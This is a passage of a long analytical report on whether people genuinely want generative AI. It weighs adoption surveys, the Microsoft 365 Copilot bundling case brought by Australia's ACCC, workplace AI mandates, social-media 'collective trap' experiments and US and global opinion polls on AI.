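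It is unclear how much the result had to do with AI. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their adverts. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that voters' anger over data centres also helped some Democrats. The election does show that the industry can't simply buy the Congress it wants. But its backers could easily afford to try again, since the four hyperscalers' capital spending passes $250 million in less than three hours.

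The third premise is therefore true in a weaker form than critics usually claim. AI companies and their investors do try to buy influence, but some of them are spending money to promote more regulation, and political spending failed where voters were attentive. Influence through government contracts may last longer, because a defence department that relies on a company's model has a reason to protect that company whoever wins the election. This influence is also harder to measure.

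### Building ahead of demand

Defenders of the spending often compare it to the railways. In the 1840s British investors put huge sums into railway companies, and Parliament approved many more lines than the companies ever built. Many shareholders lost heavily when the boom ended, but the country kept the track. In the late 1990s telecoms companies likewise laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed. Several went bankrupt soon after, but the cheap capacity they left behind later carried streaming video and cloud computing. In both cases critics were right about the bubble, but the public still got something it wanted.

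Widder and Hicks accept that railways, cars and electricity all needed heavy investment before they became useful, but argue that none of these was inevitable and that the investment itself made people dependent on them. The historian Richard White offers support for this in *Railroaded* (2011), where he argued that the lines across the American West were built too early, with public subsidies and political favours, and that the country would have been better off building them later. On that view, the fact that people eventually used a railway doesn't show that its promoters were right to build it when and where they did.

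AI data centres also leave less behind than railways. Track and fibre can last for decades, whereas about two-thirds of Google's infrastructure spending goes on equipment with a six-year life. If the boom ended in 2027, the buildings and power connections would remain useful, but most of the chips would be obsolete before new uses could appear. The model files would remain, and open-weight models would still be free to download.

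### Does profit follow what people want?

A simpler reply is that companies make money by selling people things they want. A customer who pays $20 for something presumably values it at $20 or more, so Anthropic's $17 billion in revenue that quarter is a minimum estimate of the value its customers thought they were getting. In one way, revenue is also better evidence of what people want than opinion polls are, because people don't have to pay to answer a poll.

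This is a strong reply to anyone who says that nobody wants generative AI, but the people who pay for it are increasingly employers. OpenAI's president says that businesses now provide more than half of its revenue. An employer may buy a coding tool to save on wages even if its staff dislike the tool or lose work because of it, so the purchase doesn't show whether the staff want it.

If a company charges much less than its costs, its sales overstate what customers would pay in the long run. OpenAI has grown partly by cutting prices aggressively, while losing more than a dollar on every dollar of revenue. Some of the loss pays for research into future models, so serving today's customers must cost less than the company's total spending, but nobody outside the company knows how much less.

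OpenAI began showing adverts to free ChatGPT users in February, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called that a last resort. In August OpenAI said that adverts were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is about 2% of its annualised revenue in the autumn. If that share grows, advertisers' interests will start to matter too.

Need is also different from demand. Sales don't reflect the needs of people without money, and people who live near a noisy power plant have no say in whether someone buys a chatbot subscription. In that sense, public need doesn't set the direction of AI. The same is true of cars and films, though, and most people don't conclude that those industries are driven only by power. To show that AI is different, critics have to rely on the scale of the control it offers or on evidence that people can't refuse it.

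### What founders say they want

Some founders say money and power aren't their main motives. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the company's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against this purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Directors of ordinary companies have less freedom to give up profit to benefit outsiders.

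The legal duty is weak, though. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth can sue to enforce it, so members of the public can't take Anthropic to court for neglecting humanity's interests. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the company's independent trust if the employees side with them, and thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

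OpenAI's early history shows why the motives for investing in AI are hard to separate. In 2017 its founders were arguing about who would control a planned for-profit company. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, warned Elon Musk in an email that the proposed arrangement could give Musk absolute control over an AI more capable than people. The founders were clearly thinking about power, but at least some of them wanted to prevent anyone from having too much of it.

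Someone who wants power and someone who fears who else might get it will act alike for a long time. Both will raise as much money as they can, hire the best researchers and try to stay ahead. This is why Hao can grant that OpenAI's idealism was sincere and still call the result an empire. Sincerity matters most when a company's ideals conflict with its interests, for example when it could make a lot of money by releasing a model that its own staff think is dangerous.

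### Telling a bet from indifference

While money is plentiful, a company that invests because it expects demand is hard to tell apart from one that wants control. If demand falls short, the first should cut its spending and the second should continue. The hyperscalers haven't faced this choice in AI yet. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plans by $5 billion in October, but only because suppliers were late.

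Meta told investors that its AI agent, Muse, is very expensive to run, but that it expects to cut that cost more than tenfold in the next year, which would make Muse profitable once it earns money at scale. The forecast could be wrong. Meta's division for virtual reality and related devices already lost more than $70 billion from 2020 to 2025, while few people bought headsets. Shareholders could not make Mark Zuckerberg stop the spending because he controls most of the votes in the company.

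Another test is whether most customers would stay if OpenAI raised its prices enough to cover its costs. If they did, the losses would look like ordinary investment in a popular product. If they left, critics could fairly say that investors had been subsidizing its use. It would also help to know how many people keep using AI at work when their employer lets them choose.

The most direct evidence would be companies' internal documents, especially the papers that boards saw before they approved the biggest data centres. Antitrust cases sometimes make internal documents public, as one did with Scott's email. If the board papers contain detailed forecasts of what customers would pay, and the companies cancelled projects when the forecasts looked poor, the spending was a bet on demand. If they mostly compare the company's capacity with its rivals', the critics' account is closer to the truth.

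## Do people choose generative AI, or is it pushed on them?

About one person in seven worldwide now uses ChatGPT in a given week. OpenAI put the number at 1.2 billion in November 2026, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Most of these people signed up without being told to, which counts against critics' claim that companies force generative AI on the public. But technology companies have also added AI to products people already used, sometimes at a higher price, and some employers now tell their staff to use it.

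Few ChatGPT users pay for it. Search Engine Land reported that in February, when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million paying business users. There was roughly one consumer subscriber for every 18 weekly users. People who use a free product every week presumably want it, but this is weaker evidence than a purchase because they give up only time.

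### How fast people took it up

The best American figures come from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who have surveyed people aged 18 to 64 about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. Each round has about 5,000 respondents from a commercial online panel. The researchers weight the answers to match the government's labour survey, and their results on earnings and working hours are close to the official ones.

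Nearly 40% of survey respondents had used generative AI by August 2024, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports 45% for late 2024, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports 62% for May 2026. The Stanford page also reports that nearly 90% of users use the tools every week but only a quarter use them every day. If those shares apply to the 62%, about 15% of working-age Americans use generative AI daily.

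The internet reached 20% of Americans after two years, and the personal computer after three. The economists count from each technology's first mass-market product, which for generative AI was ChatGPT. By that measure, people adopted generative AI at work faster than the PC, and the gap is wider when private use is included.

Generative AI had an advantage over the PC in speed of adoption, because the cheapest IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981, whereas ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned. Generative AI's fast start therefore reflects how easy it was to try as well as how much people wanted it. Weekly use is stronger evidence of demand, since people could have tried it once and stopped.

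### What people use it for

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI. They used software to sort the messages, so no researcher read them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year, although the number of work messages also more than tripled.

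Nearly 80% of conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, for example by correcting or translating it. Only 4.2% of messages were about programming, and 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection.

The sample covered only consumer accounts, leaving out people who use ChatGPT through an employer's subscription, so the true share of work use must be higher. The sorting of conversations is also less reliable than it looks. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared chat records from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft with workers' own reports. The software had classed more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, though only 2.4% of workers have a job that officially includes that task. A lawyer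 who asks a chatbot to tidy up a contract is doing legal work, but the software usually has no data on the user's job.

These problems affect the exact shares more than the main finding. People used their own ChatGPT accounts mostly for private purposes, and it is hard to see who could have made them do so.

### What is it worth to its users?

Sales figures are a poor guide to the value of a product that most people get free. In 2025, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson instead offered a representative sample of Americans a choice between keeping generative AI for a month and giving it up for money. By varying the payment, they estimated that people needed $98 on average to go without it.

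That is $1,176 per user per year, or about $97 billion across roughly 82 million users, many times what the AI companies earned from American customers. Economists call this consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the yearly figure at $172 billion.

The method has a good record with free products such as search engines, and it measures value that sales figures leave out. But a few people who depend heavily on the tools can pull up the average. People also tend to demand more for giving up something they have than they would pay to get it, which may partly explain why the average user wanted $98 when so few will pay $20 a month. And each person was deciding whether to give up AI while everybody else kept using it, which matters a great deal.

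### When use doesn't show what people want

Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices, an approach called revealed preference. If a shop sells apples and pears at the same price and a customer takes a pear, the customer presumably doesn't prefer apples.

A purchase shows what a customer prefers only if he could have chosen the alternative and knew about it. Bundling breaks this condition. Suppose a man would pay up to $200 a year for a word processor and a spreadsheet, and nothing for an AI assistant. If a company sells the programs only with the assistant, for $159, he buys the bundle. If it also offers the programs alone for $109, he buys those. He wants the same thing in both cases, but in the first he counts as an AI customer.

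Google's office software shows how a company can lose, or get rid of, information about which customers want AI. Until January 2025, a business on a common plan paid $12 a month for each employee and could add Gemini for another $20. Google then included Gemini in the plan and charged everyone $14. Businesses that wanted Gemini saved $18 a month per employee, while those that didn't paid $2 more. After that, the sales figures no longer showed which customers wanted Gemini.

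Turning on a free feature by default has a similar effect. When Google introduced AI summaries in American search results in May 2024, it offered no setting to turn them off, so people saw them without having asked for them.

### Copilot in Microsoft 365

Regulators have examined one case of bundling in detail. On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Australian home versions of Microsoft 365, its subscription for Word, Excel and other office programs. It also announced that the annual price would rise from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan.

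Microsoft sent two emails to subscribers whose plans renewed automatically. A customer whose plan ran out on 19 April 2025 got the first on 9 January, announcing the AI features and the new price. In the second, on 13 April, Microsoft said it would charge A$159 unless the customer cancelled.

Subscribers had a third option, a "Classic" plan that kept their existing features at the old price, without Copilot. Neither email mentioned it. To find it, a customer had to open the account page and select "Cancel subscription", and the offer appeared on the next screen. People who had found the plan by chance told the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the country's consumer regulator, or wrote about it on Reddit.

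The ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator, took Microsoft to the Federal Court on 27 October 2025. According to its *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the company deliberately hid the cheaper Classic plans, which don't include Copilot, misleading about 2.7 million customers. If all of them renewed at the higher price, they paid A$108 million to A$135 million more in a year. Some would have chosen Copilot anyway, so the real loss is smaller. The regulator wants penalties and compensation, and the maximum penalty for each breach is at least A$50 million.

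Microsoft apologised within about ten days. "We fell short of our standards here," the company said, according to techpartner.news' *Microsoft issues apology for AI-linked subscription price hikes*. It emailed subscribers, offering to let them stay on their plan or switch to Classic with a refund. According to a copy of the email on Microsoft Learn (2025), the company's help site, the deadline was 31 December 2025 and the refund was only for Australians who had received the message. Some of the emails had the wrong link, CX Today's *Microsoft's Refund Glitch Deepens Customer Trust Challenge Amid Australian Legal Action* reported.

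The apology didn't end the case. Microsoft has since filed a defence, which an Australian law firm summarised in July 2026 in Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026). The company accepts that neither its emails nor its October blog post mentioned Classic. But it makes several arguments:

- Subscribers to software expect it to change, and Copilot was part of that.
- Classic was a temporary offer to keep customers who were about to leave, so the cancellation page was the right place for it.
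- The emails told people how to manage or cancel their subscriptions.
- A blog post in January 2025 did mention Classic.
- Microsoft's Australian company is only a reseller and shouldn't be liable for what its American parent wrote.

Microsoft also points out that, apart from currency adjustments, it had not raised these prices since it launched the plans in about 2013 and 2014. Australian consumer prices rose by about a third over that time, so the 29% increase for families roughly matched inflation, while the 45% increase for individuals exceeded it.

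It is a weaker answer to the complaint about the emails. The lawyers at Maddocks think Microsoft will have difficulty, because Australian courts look at the overall impression a message gives an ordinary reader, and the emails presented two choices when readers had three. They were commenting on the written arguments, before any ruling.

Other regulators have followed. In June 2026 the Italian Competition Authority opened an investigation into whether Microsoft had made it clear that the more expensive subscription now included AI. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened one on 27 July. Microsoft gave British subscribers Copilot free until their next renewal, then moved them to a plan that cost about £25 a year more, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*. The CMA says on its case page, *Microsoft* (2026), that it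 has made no finding and will give an update by the end of the year. New Zealand's regulator declined to investigate the same practice, according to Consumer NZ, the consumer group that had complained to it.

Whatever the court decides, a customer who renewed after reading those emails might only have wanted to keep using Word, so the renewal doesn't show that they wanted Copilot.

### When the employer decides

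Some employers require their staff to use AI tools. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in April 2025 that using AI was now a basic expectation, and that teams should show why AI couldn't do a job before asking to hire someone. Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said later that year that he had fired engineers who had no good reason for not trying the company's AI coding tools.

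There is no good count of how many employers have such rules, but surveys measure how many workers feel pressure to use AI, which can come from a manager's hints as well as from an order. In *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), from SHRM, an American association of human-resources managers, 45% of early-career workers reported such pressure, and no other group reported a higher share.

Mandates also make usage figures less reliable as a measure of demand. An employee whose manager tracks AI use can ask the chatbot a pointless question every morning and be counted as a daily user. A mandate can still turn out well, because people may like a tool they would never have tried otherwise. But the evidence for this has to come from what they do once the mandate ends, or what they say when their manager isn't listening.

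Employees post anonymously on the job-review site Glassdoor. In August 2026, Glassdoor economist Chris Martin published an analysis of every mention of AI in the site's reviews. Mentions had more than tripled in the year to May. The share that were positive fell from 81% in 2019 to 43% in 2026, when 53% were negative.

Brian Merchant, a historian of the Luddites, discussed the results in *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026). Directors and more senior managers wrote about AI most positively. Sales managers made about two positive comments for every negative one. Product managers, recruiters and software engineers also leaned positive. Writers, teachers, accountants, customer-service staff and IT workers were negative.

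Insurance claims adjusters, who decide how much an insurer should pay out, stood out, with 98% of their comments about AI being negative. Claims Journal (2026) quoted reviews that suggest why. One complained that the company was "tracking and forcing individual AI usage", and another described spending 15 to 20 minutes at a time correcting AI mistakes that supervisors hadn't checked. Advertisements for adjusters' jobs have also fallen by more than half.

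Merchant concludes that how people feel about AI at work depends mostly on how much power they have there. Senior managers decide when to use it and don't lose their jobs over a clumsy AI-written memo. An accountant has to use what the company bought and answer for its errors. Some findings from Bick and colleagues support this. Where workers used AI more than its technical abilities would predict, they tended to have a lot of freedom in how they worked.

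Glassdoor's figures don't fully support Merchant's claim that workers seem to like AI less the more they are exposed to it. Software engineers are among the most exposed, and they lean positive. The fall since 2019 also doesn't mean that the same people changed their minds. Few ordinary jobs involved AI in 2019, so many of the reviewers who mentioned it then probably worked for companies that were building it.

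The word "negative" needs care too. Glassdoor asks reviewers to list pros and cons separately, and its 53% is the share of AI comments that appeared under "cons", according to HCAMag's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*. These are the reasons that critical reviewers gave:

| Complaint | Share |
|---|---|
| AI may replace workers | 20% |
| The company forces AI tools on staff | 14% |
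| The company focuses on AI at the expense of its main business | 13% |
| The company uses AI for surveillance or for messages to staff | 10% |
| The company is too slow to adopt AI | 9% |
| Management expects too much from AI | 8% |
| AI may disrupt or replace the company's line of business | 7% |

Nearly one in ten critics wanted more AI. If the percentages refer to negative comments, as they seem to, complaints about being forced to use AI make up about 7% of everything reviewers wrote about it. That is a minimum, because someone who resents a mandate may complain about low pay instead. Positive comments don't necessarily show that reviewers like the tools, since in 44% of them the reviewer was pleased that the company was profiting from the AI boom.

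Another analysis of Glassdoor reviews looked at companies instead of jobs. The AIDE Institute, a research group that tracks how businesses adopt AI, compared what each company's leaders said about AI with what the company had done. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) reported that reviews were most negative where leaders' claims exceeded the results. Even at those companies, only 27.5% of AI-related reviews were negative, about half of Glassdoor's overall figure. The two analyses evidently measured negativity differently, so neither percentage deserves much weight by itself.

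### The fear of falling behind

A person can choose a product freely, with full information and no pressure from an employer, and still wish it didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) showed this for social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. Their experiments with more than 1,000 American college students used real money to give the students a reason to answer honestly.

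The researchers first asked how much a student would want to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while other students stayed on. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By the method that Collis and Brynjolfsson used for AI, both products would look very valuable. The researchers then asked about a deactivation that included other students at the university. The average user was willing to pay $28 to have this happen on TikTok and $10 on Instagram. The researchers estimated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the product existed.

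The students' reasoning made sense. Being the only one without TikTok means missing what your friends are talking about, but that problem disappears if they leave too. Each student who stays makes leaving harder for everyone else, so all of them can end up in a situation that most of them dislike.

AI could work like this wherever people compete, including in exams and for jobs, promotions and grants. Suppose ten people apply for a job and nine use a chatbot to polish their letters. The tenth has good reason to do the same, even if all ten would rather write their own and would end up ranked as before once everyone had used the chatbot.

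In *The Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents how much they would pay for their teenagers to have unrestricted AI tools for schoolwork. Parents offered more when they believed more other teenagers had the tools, and this social effect raised what they would pay by over 60%. When told about possible harms, parents thought less of AI and became more likely to favour banning it, but they were willing to pay just as much as before. A parent can consistently want no child to have a tool and still pay for it so that their own child isn't the only one without it.

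That is strong evidence that the trap exists in schooling, but it covers parents deciding for their children, and most adults use AI for themselves. The most useful experiment would repeat the TikTok study with chatbots, comparing how much people would have to be paid to give them up alone with how much they would have to be paid if their classmates or colleagues gave them up too. No one appears to have published such an experiment. Until someone does, the $97 billion is best read as what AI is worth to users individually while everyone else has it, which could be well above what it is worth to them as a group.

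### How much of the use is voluntary?

Private use is mostly voluntary. Much of it is asking for information or advice, and someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a tap isn't competing with anyone. Students are the main exception, and tutoring or teaching accounts for about a tenth of ChatGPT messages.

Some private use begins with a push at work. Bick and colleagues found that people who were more likely to use AI at work for reasons outside their control were also more likely to use it at home. They think that once people have made the effort to learn the tools, they find other uses for them. People who keep using the tools in their own time, with no manager watching, have presumably found them useful, though critics could say that the push at work created the demand.

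Surveys disagree about how many people use generative AI at work. Bick and colleagues and the polling company Gallup find that the share is rising towards half of workers, while another survey found a fall. Many workers seem to have started before their employers did, which suggests that orders from above explain only part of this use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reported that at the end of 2025 about 18% of American firms had adopted AI, but about 41% of workers were using generative AI for their jobs. Part of the gap arises because most firms are tiny and large firms employ many people, but some of it must come from staff using tools on their own initiative.

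People in the same job also differ in whether they use AI. Bick and colleagues call its use at work "widespread but shallow". In four in five occupations, more than 20% of workers use it, but only one in six occupations have more than 70% using it, and no single task reaches 70%. If most employers enforced mandates, use within many of these occupations should be closer to universal. Most use at work therefore probably involves at least some choice by the worker, though a claims adjuster with a usage target has much less choice than a director who uses AI when it suits.

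Companies' usage figures for AI built into other products are the weakest evidence of demand. A person shown an AI summary above search results may have wanted it, ignored it or been unable to avoid it, but is counted as a user in each case. A fair test would clearly ask customers whether they want the AI and charge them less if they say no. Microsoft's refund email to its Australian subscribers came fairly close, though the company sent it only after the regulator had sued. The share who gave up Copilot for a refund would be much better evidence of demand than the number who had renewed.

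## What does the public think of generative AI?

More Americans have a negative view of AI than a positive one, even though a huge number of people use chatbots. Someone can find a product useful every week and still wish that nobody had invented it. Estimates of how many people feel that way depend a good deal on who is surveyed and how.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys from the same year. Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, included only surveys that choose people at random and publish their full wording. In all five, more answers were negative than positive.

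In the best-known question, Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (*American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Quinnipiac University also asked about harm and good, but without a middle answer.

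| Survey | Dates (2026) | Adults | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| Gallup and Bentley | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The other two surveys came from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania, which polled 1,320 adults in June and July, and from Ipsos, which polled 2,545 adults in October for ABC News and The Washington Post. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

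### What a middle answer does

Gallup and Quinnipiac asked similar questions, but Quinnipiac's share of positive answers was nearly four times Gallup's, while its share of negative answers was only 1.4 times as high. If both had asked the same people, the 52% who chose Gallup's middle answer would have split into 25 points for good, 16 for harm and 11 for neither. The comparison is rough because Gallup asked what AI does and Quinnipiac asked what people expect it to do. But it suggests that people who choose the middle answer lean slightly towards AI when they have to choose between good and harm.

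Pew's ratio of more than five concerned people for every excited one therefore makes opinion look more lopsided than it is. Quinnipiac's ratio is about 1.6 to one. Both accurately reflect people's answers, but a critic who quotes only Pew's is choosing the question that produced the more dramatic result.

Questions about the speed of AI give steadier results. In February, 63% of the 5,119 adults in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% weren't sure. In September, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of 2,140 adults thought the pace was too fast, roughly 25% thought it was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. That survey was by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's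 research organisation NORC. Almost everybody in it gave an opinion, yet the "too fast" share hardly differed from Pew's, so people who aren't sure evidently don't add much to that share.

### Random samples and volunteers

Many polls about AI use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, usually for small rewards. Pew instead mails invitations to randomly chosen addresses, so people can't volunteer. The addresses come from the US Postal Service's list, which covers 90–98% of the population, and Pew invites the adult in each household who has the next birthday (Park, 2026, *Methodology*).

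Random recruitment has problems too. In October, 88% of the panel members Pew approached answered, but the response rate was only 3% after counting everyone who had ignored the first letter or later dropped out. Weighting can correct imbalances in age, sex and education, but not in traits that nobody measured, such as a dislike of answering strangers' questions.

Opt-in panels have this problem too, and a worse one is that some members click through without reading to collect the reward. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew found 3% when it asked its random panel. If 3% is right, about 18 careless people in every 100, all clicking "agree", would be enough to produce the 20%. These errors inflate rare opinions most, and enthusiasm for AI is now rare.

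A commercial online panel can still give good results. The panel Bick and colleagues used to measure AI use matched official figures on earnings and working hours. But there is no official figure for how people feel about AI, so nobody can check an opinion poll this way.

### The trend since 2021

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the longest consistent series:

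| Year | More concerned, all adults | More excited, all adults | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

In 2021 Pew introduced the question with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", so that year's result isn't strictly comparable with later ones. Pew used the same wording in December 2022 and August 2023, and concern rose by 14 points between those two surveys. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before the first of them, so the rise coincides with the arrival of generative AI in most people's lives.

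The total has barely changed since, but concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. People aged 65 and over are still the most worried, at 59%, but adults under 30, who were the least worried in 2021, now come second.

On other questions, opinion of AI worsened more clearly this year. The share of Gallup respondents who said AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, returning to about its 2023 level of 40%. Among adults under 30 it reached 47%, up from 30% in 2023.

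Pew's latest survey, of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October, had similar results. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people now worry that AI is moving too fast. The shares who expect it to harm the environment and schools over the next 20 years also rose sharply, with young adults driving both increases. People were especially wary of AI's effect on news and relationships, according to *Americans have majorly soured on AI this year, Pew poll finds* (Bonk, 2026).

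The Sentience Institute, a think tank interested in the moral status of AI, has asked people since 2021 whether robots and AI may harm future generations. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Polling Shows That Americans Despise AI More With Every Passing Year* that agreement rose from 49% to 66%. Wilkins doesn't explain how the institute finds its respondents, and people tend to agree with survey statements, so the increase is better evidence of public opinion than either percentage alone.

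### Party, age and sex

Both parties are worried about AI, Democrats more so. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. AP-NORC found a wider gap on speed, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thinking AI was developing too fast. Chatbot use in February was about the same in both parties, at 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots, at 66%, and also the most likely to expect AI to harm society, at 48%. Among people over 65, 23% use chatbots and 35% expect harm, though a fifth weren't sure what to expect.

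Women and men are now about equally likely to use chatbots, but women are less likely to use them daily (20%, compared with 27% of men). A third of women expect AI to have a negative effect on them personally over the next 20 years and 17% expect a positive one, while men are almost evenly split between the two.

Expectations vary at least as much by income. About 34% of people with high incomes expect to gain personally and 24% expect to lose, while 17% of people with low incomes expect to gain and 32% expect to lose. Asian Americans are the only racial or ethnic group in which more people expect to gain than to lose.

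### AI in general or generative AI?

Nearly all of these questions are about "AI", which could mean a chatbot, a face-recognition camera or a fictional robot. In its February survey, Pew asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI or large language models (6%). About 42% therefore thought of something generative. Americans who tell pollsters that AI worries them are most likely to be thinking of chatbots, but a majority may have something else in mind.

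Pew also asked 2,605 chatbot users about the tools themselves, and their answers were much friendlier:

| Effect of using chatbots on | Helps | Hurts |
|---|---|---|
| How productive you are | 61% | 9% |
| How informed you are | 58% | 10% |
| How creative you are | 43% | 22% |
| How happy you are | 16% | 9% |
| Your relationships | 13% | 15% |

Among chatbot users, 36% enjoyed using chatbots a great deal or a fair amount, 38% somewhat, and 25% not much or not at all. People who dislike chatbots can stop using them, so users' opinions are probably more favorable than the general public's.

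People seem to feel differently about generative AI when somebody else uses it on them than when they use it themselves. For example, a person might happily ask ChatGPT to improve a wedding speech but feel cheated on learning that the best man did the same. Kennedy (2025), in *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, reported on seven situations in which people discover that AI was involved in something. Reactions leaned negative in all seven, though many people had no opinion either way.

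### Outside the United States

Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covered 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos usually runs its international surveys online, and in poorer countries online panels mostly reach people in cities with more education than average. This may explain some of the enthusiasm.

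In early 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. In the median country, 34% were more concerned and 16% more excited. The share who were mainly concerned ranged from 16% in South Korea to about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Brazil's high level of concern is also a reason not to treat Latin America as a bloc.

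Essays claiming that people hate generative AI are mostly about Americans, and to some extent other Westerners. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, and the United States has fewer than 350 million people, so most users must live elsewhere, and claims that "the public" rejects the technology leave them out.

ChatGPT is much the same product in Seoul as in Chicago, so its quality can't explain why Americans are about three times as likely as South Koreans to be mainly concerned about AI. The gap probably has more to do with what people expect from their employers, their government and AI companies. A critic might add that Americans know these companies best, since most are American.

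### Why do use and dislike rise together?

Both users and non-users of chatbots worry about AI. About half of American adults don't use chatbots. Of those, 60% give lack of interest as a major reason, and 54% cite worries about their personal information. If 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots and 48% expect AI to harm society, at least 14% must do both, and the true share is probably a good deal higher. In a statement that The Next Web (2026) quoted, Jeffrey Gottfried of Pew said that Americans may use AI but are "still highly skeptical of it".

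The economist Paul Krugman has the fullest account of the hostility. Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, points out that Americans used to welcome new information technology. In 1999 Pew found very positive views of computers and the internet. Krugman offers five reasons why AI is different:

- The companies frightened people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Krugman thinks companies made such predictions to impress investors and scare businesses into buying.
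- Employers and products such as Google's search engine force AI on people.
- Data centres are a visible reminder of the costs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% would oppose one in their neighbourhood and 14% would support it.
- Technology companies had already lost the public's trust. In 2015, 71% thought they had a good effect on the country, but that goodwill had gone by 2022.
- People associate AI with the very rich men who promote it, and with growing inequality.

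The timing fits some of these explanations better than others. Concern jumped in the first half of 2023, before Google put AI summaries in its search results and two years before Amodei's forecast or Shopify's AI mandate. Pressure to use AI may have added to the discontent since then, but it can't have started it. Frightening talk from the companies did come early enough to have contributed. In May 2023, Amodei, Sam Altman and many others signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Polls can't show whether they meant it or were selling something.

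Fear for jobs is widespread and rising, but people's overall view of AI doesn't always move with it. Pew found that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%, and their concern about AI grew too. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share edged up from 69% to 72% while their concern about AI fell. In Gallup's surveys, the share expecting job losses barely moved between 2023 and 2025, while the share saying AI does "more harm than good" fell by nine points.

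In Pew's 2025 polling, 61% of respondents wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. This is the closest result in these polls to the critics' complaint that AI is being forced on people, but it covers uses as different as a bank's credit checks and an unwanted chatbot in a word processor.

**Poor output.** Bad results annoy people but don't explain the trend in opinion. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of people who get news from chatbots come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. For every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026, most people still thought AI did worse than humans. But the share who thought so fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Over the same period, the share who thought AI did more harm than good hardly moved, from 40% to 39%.

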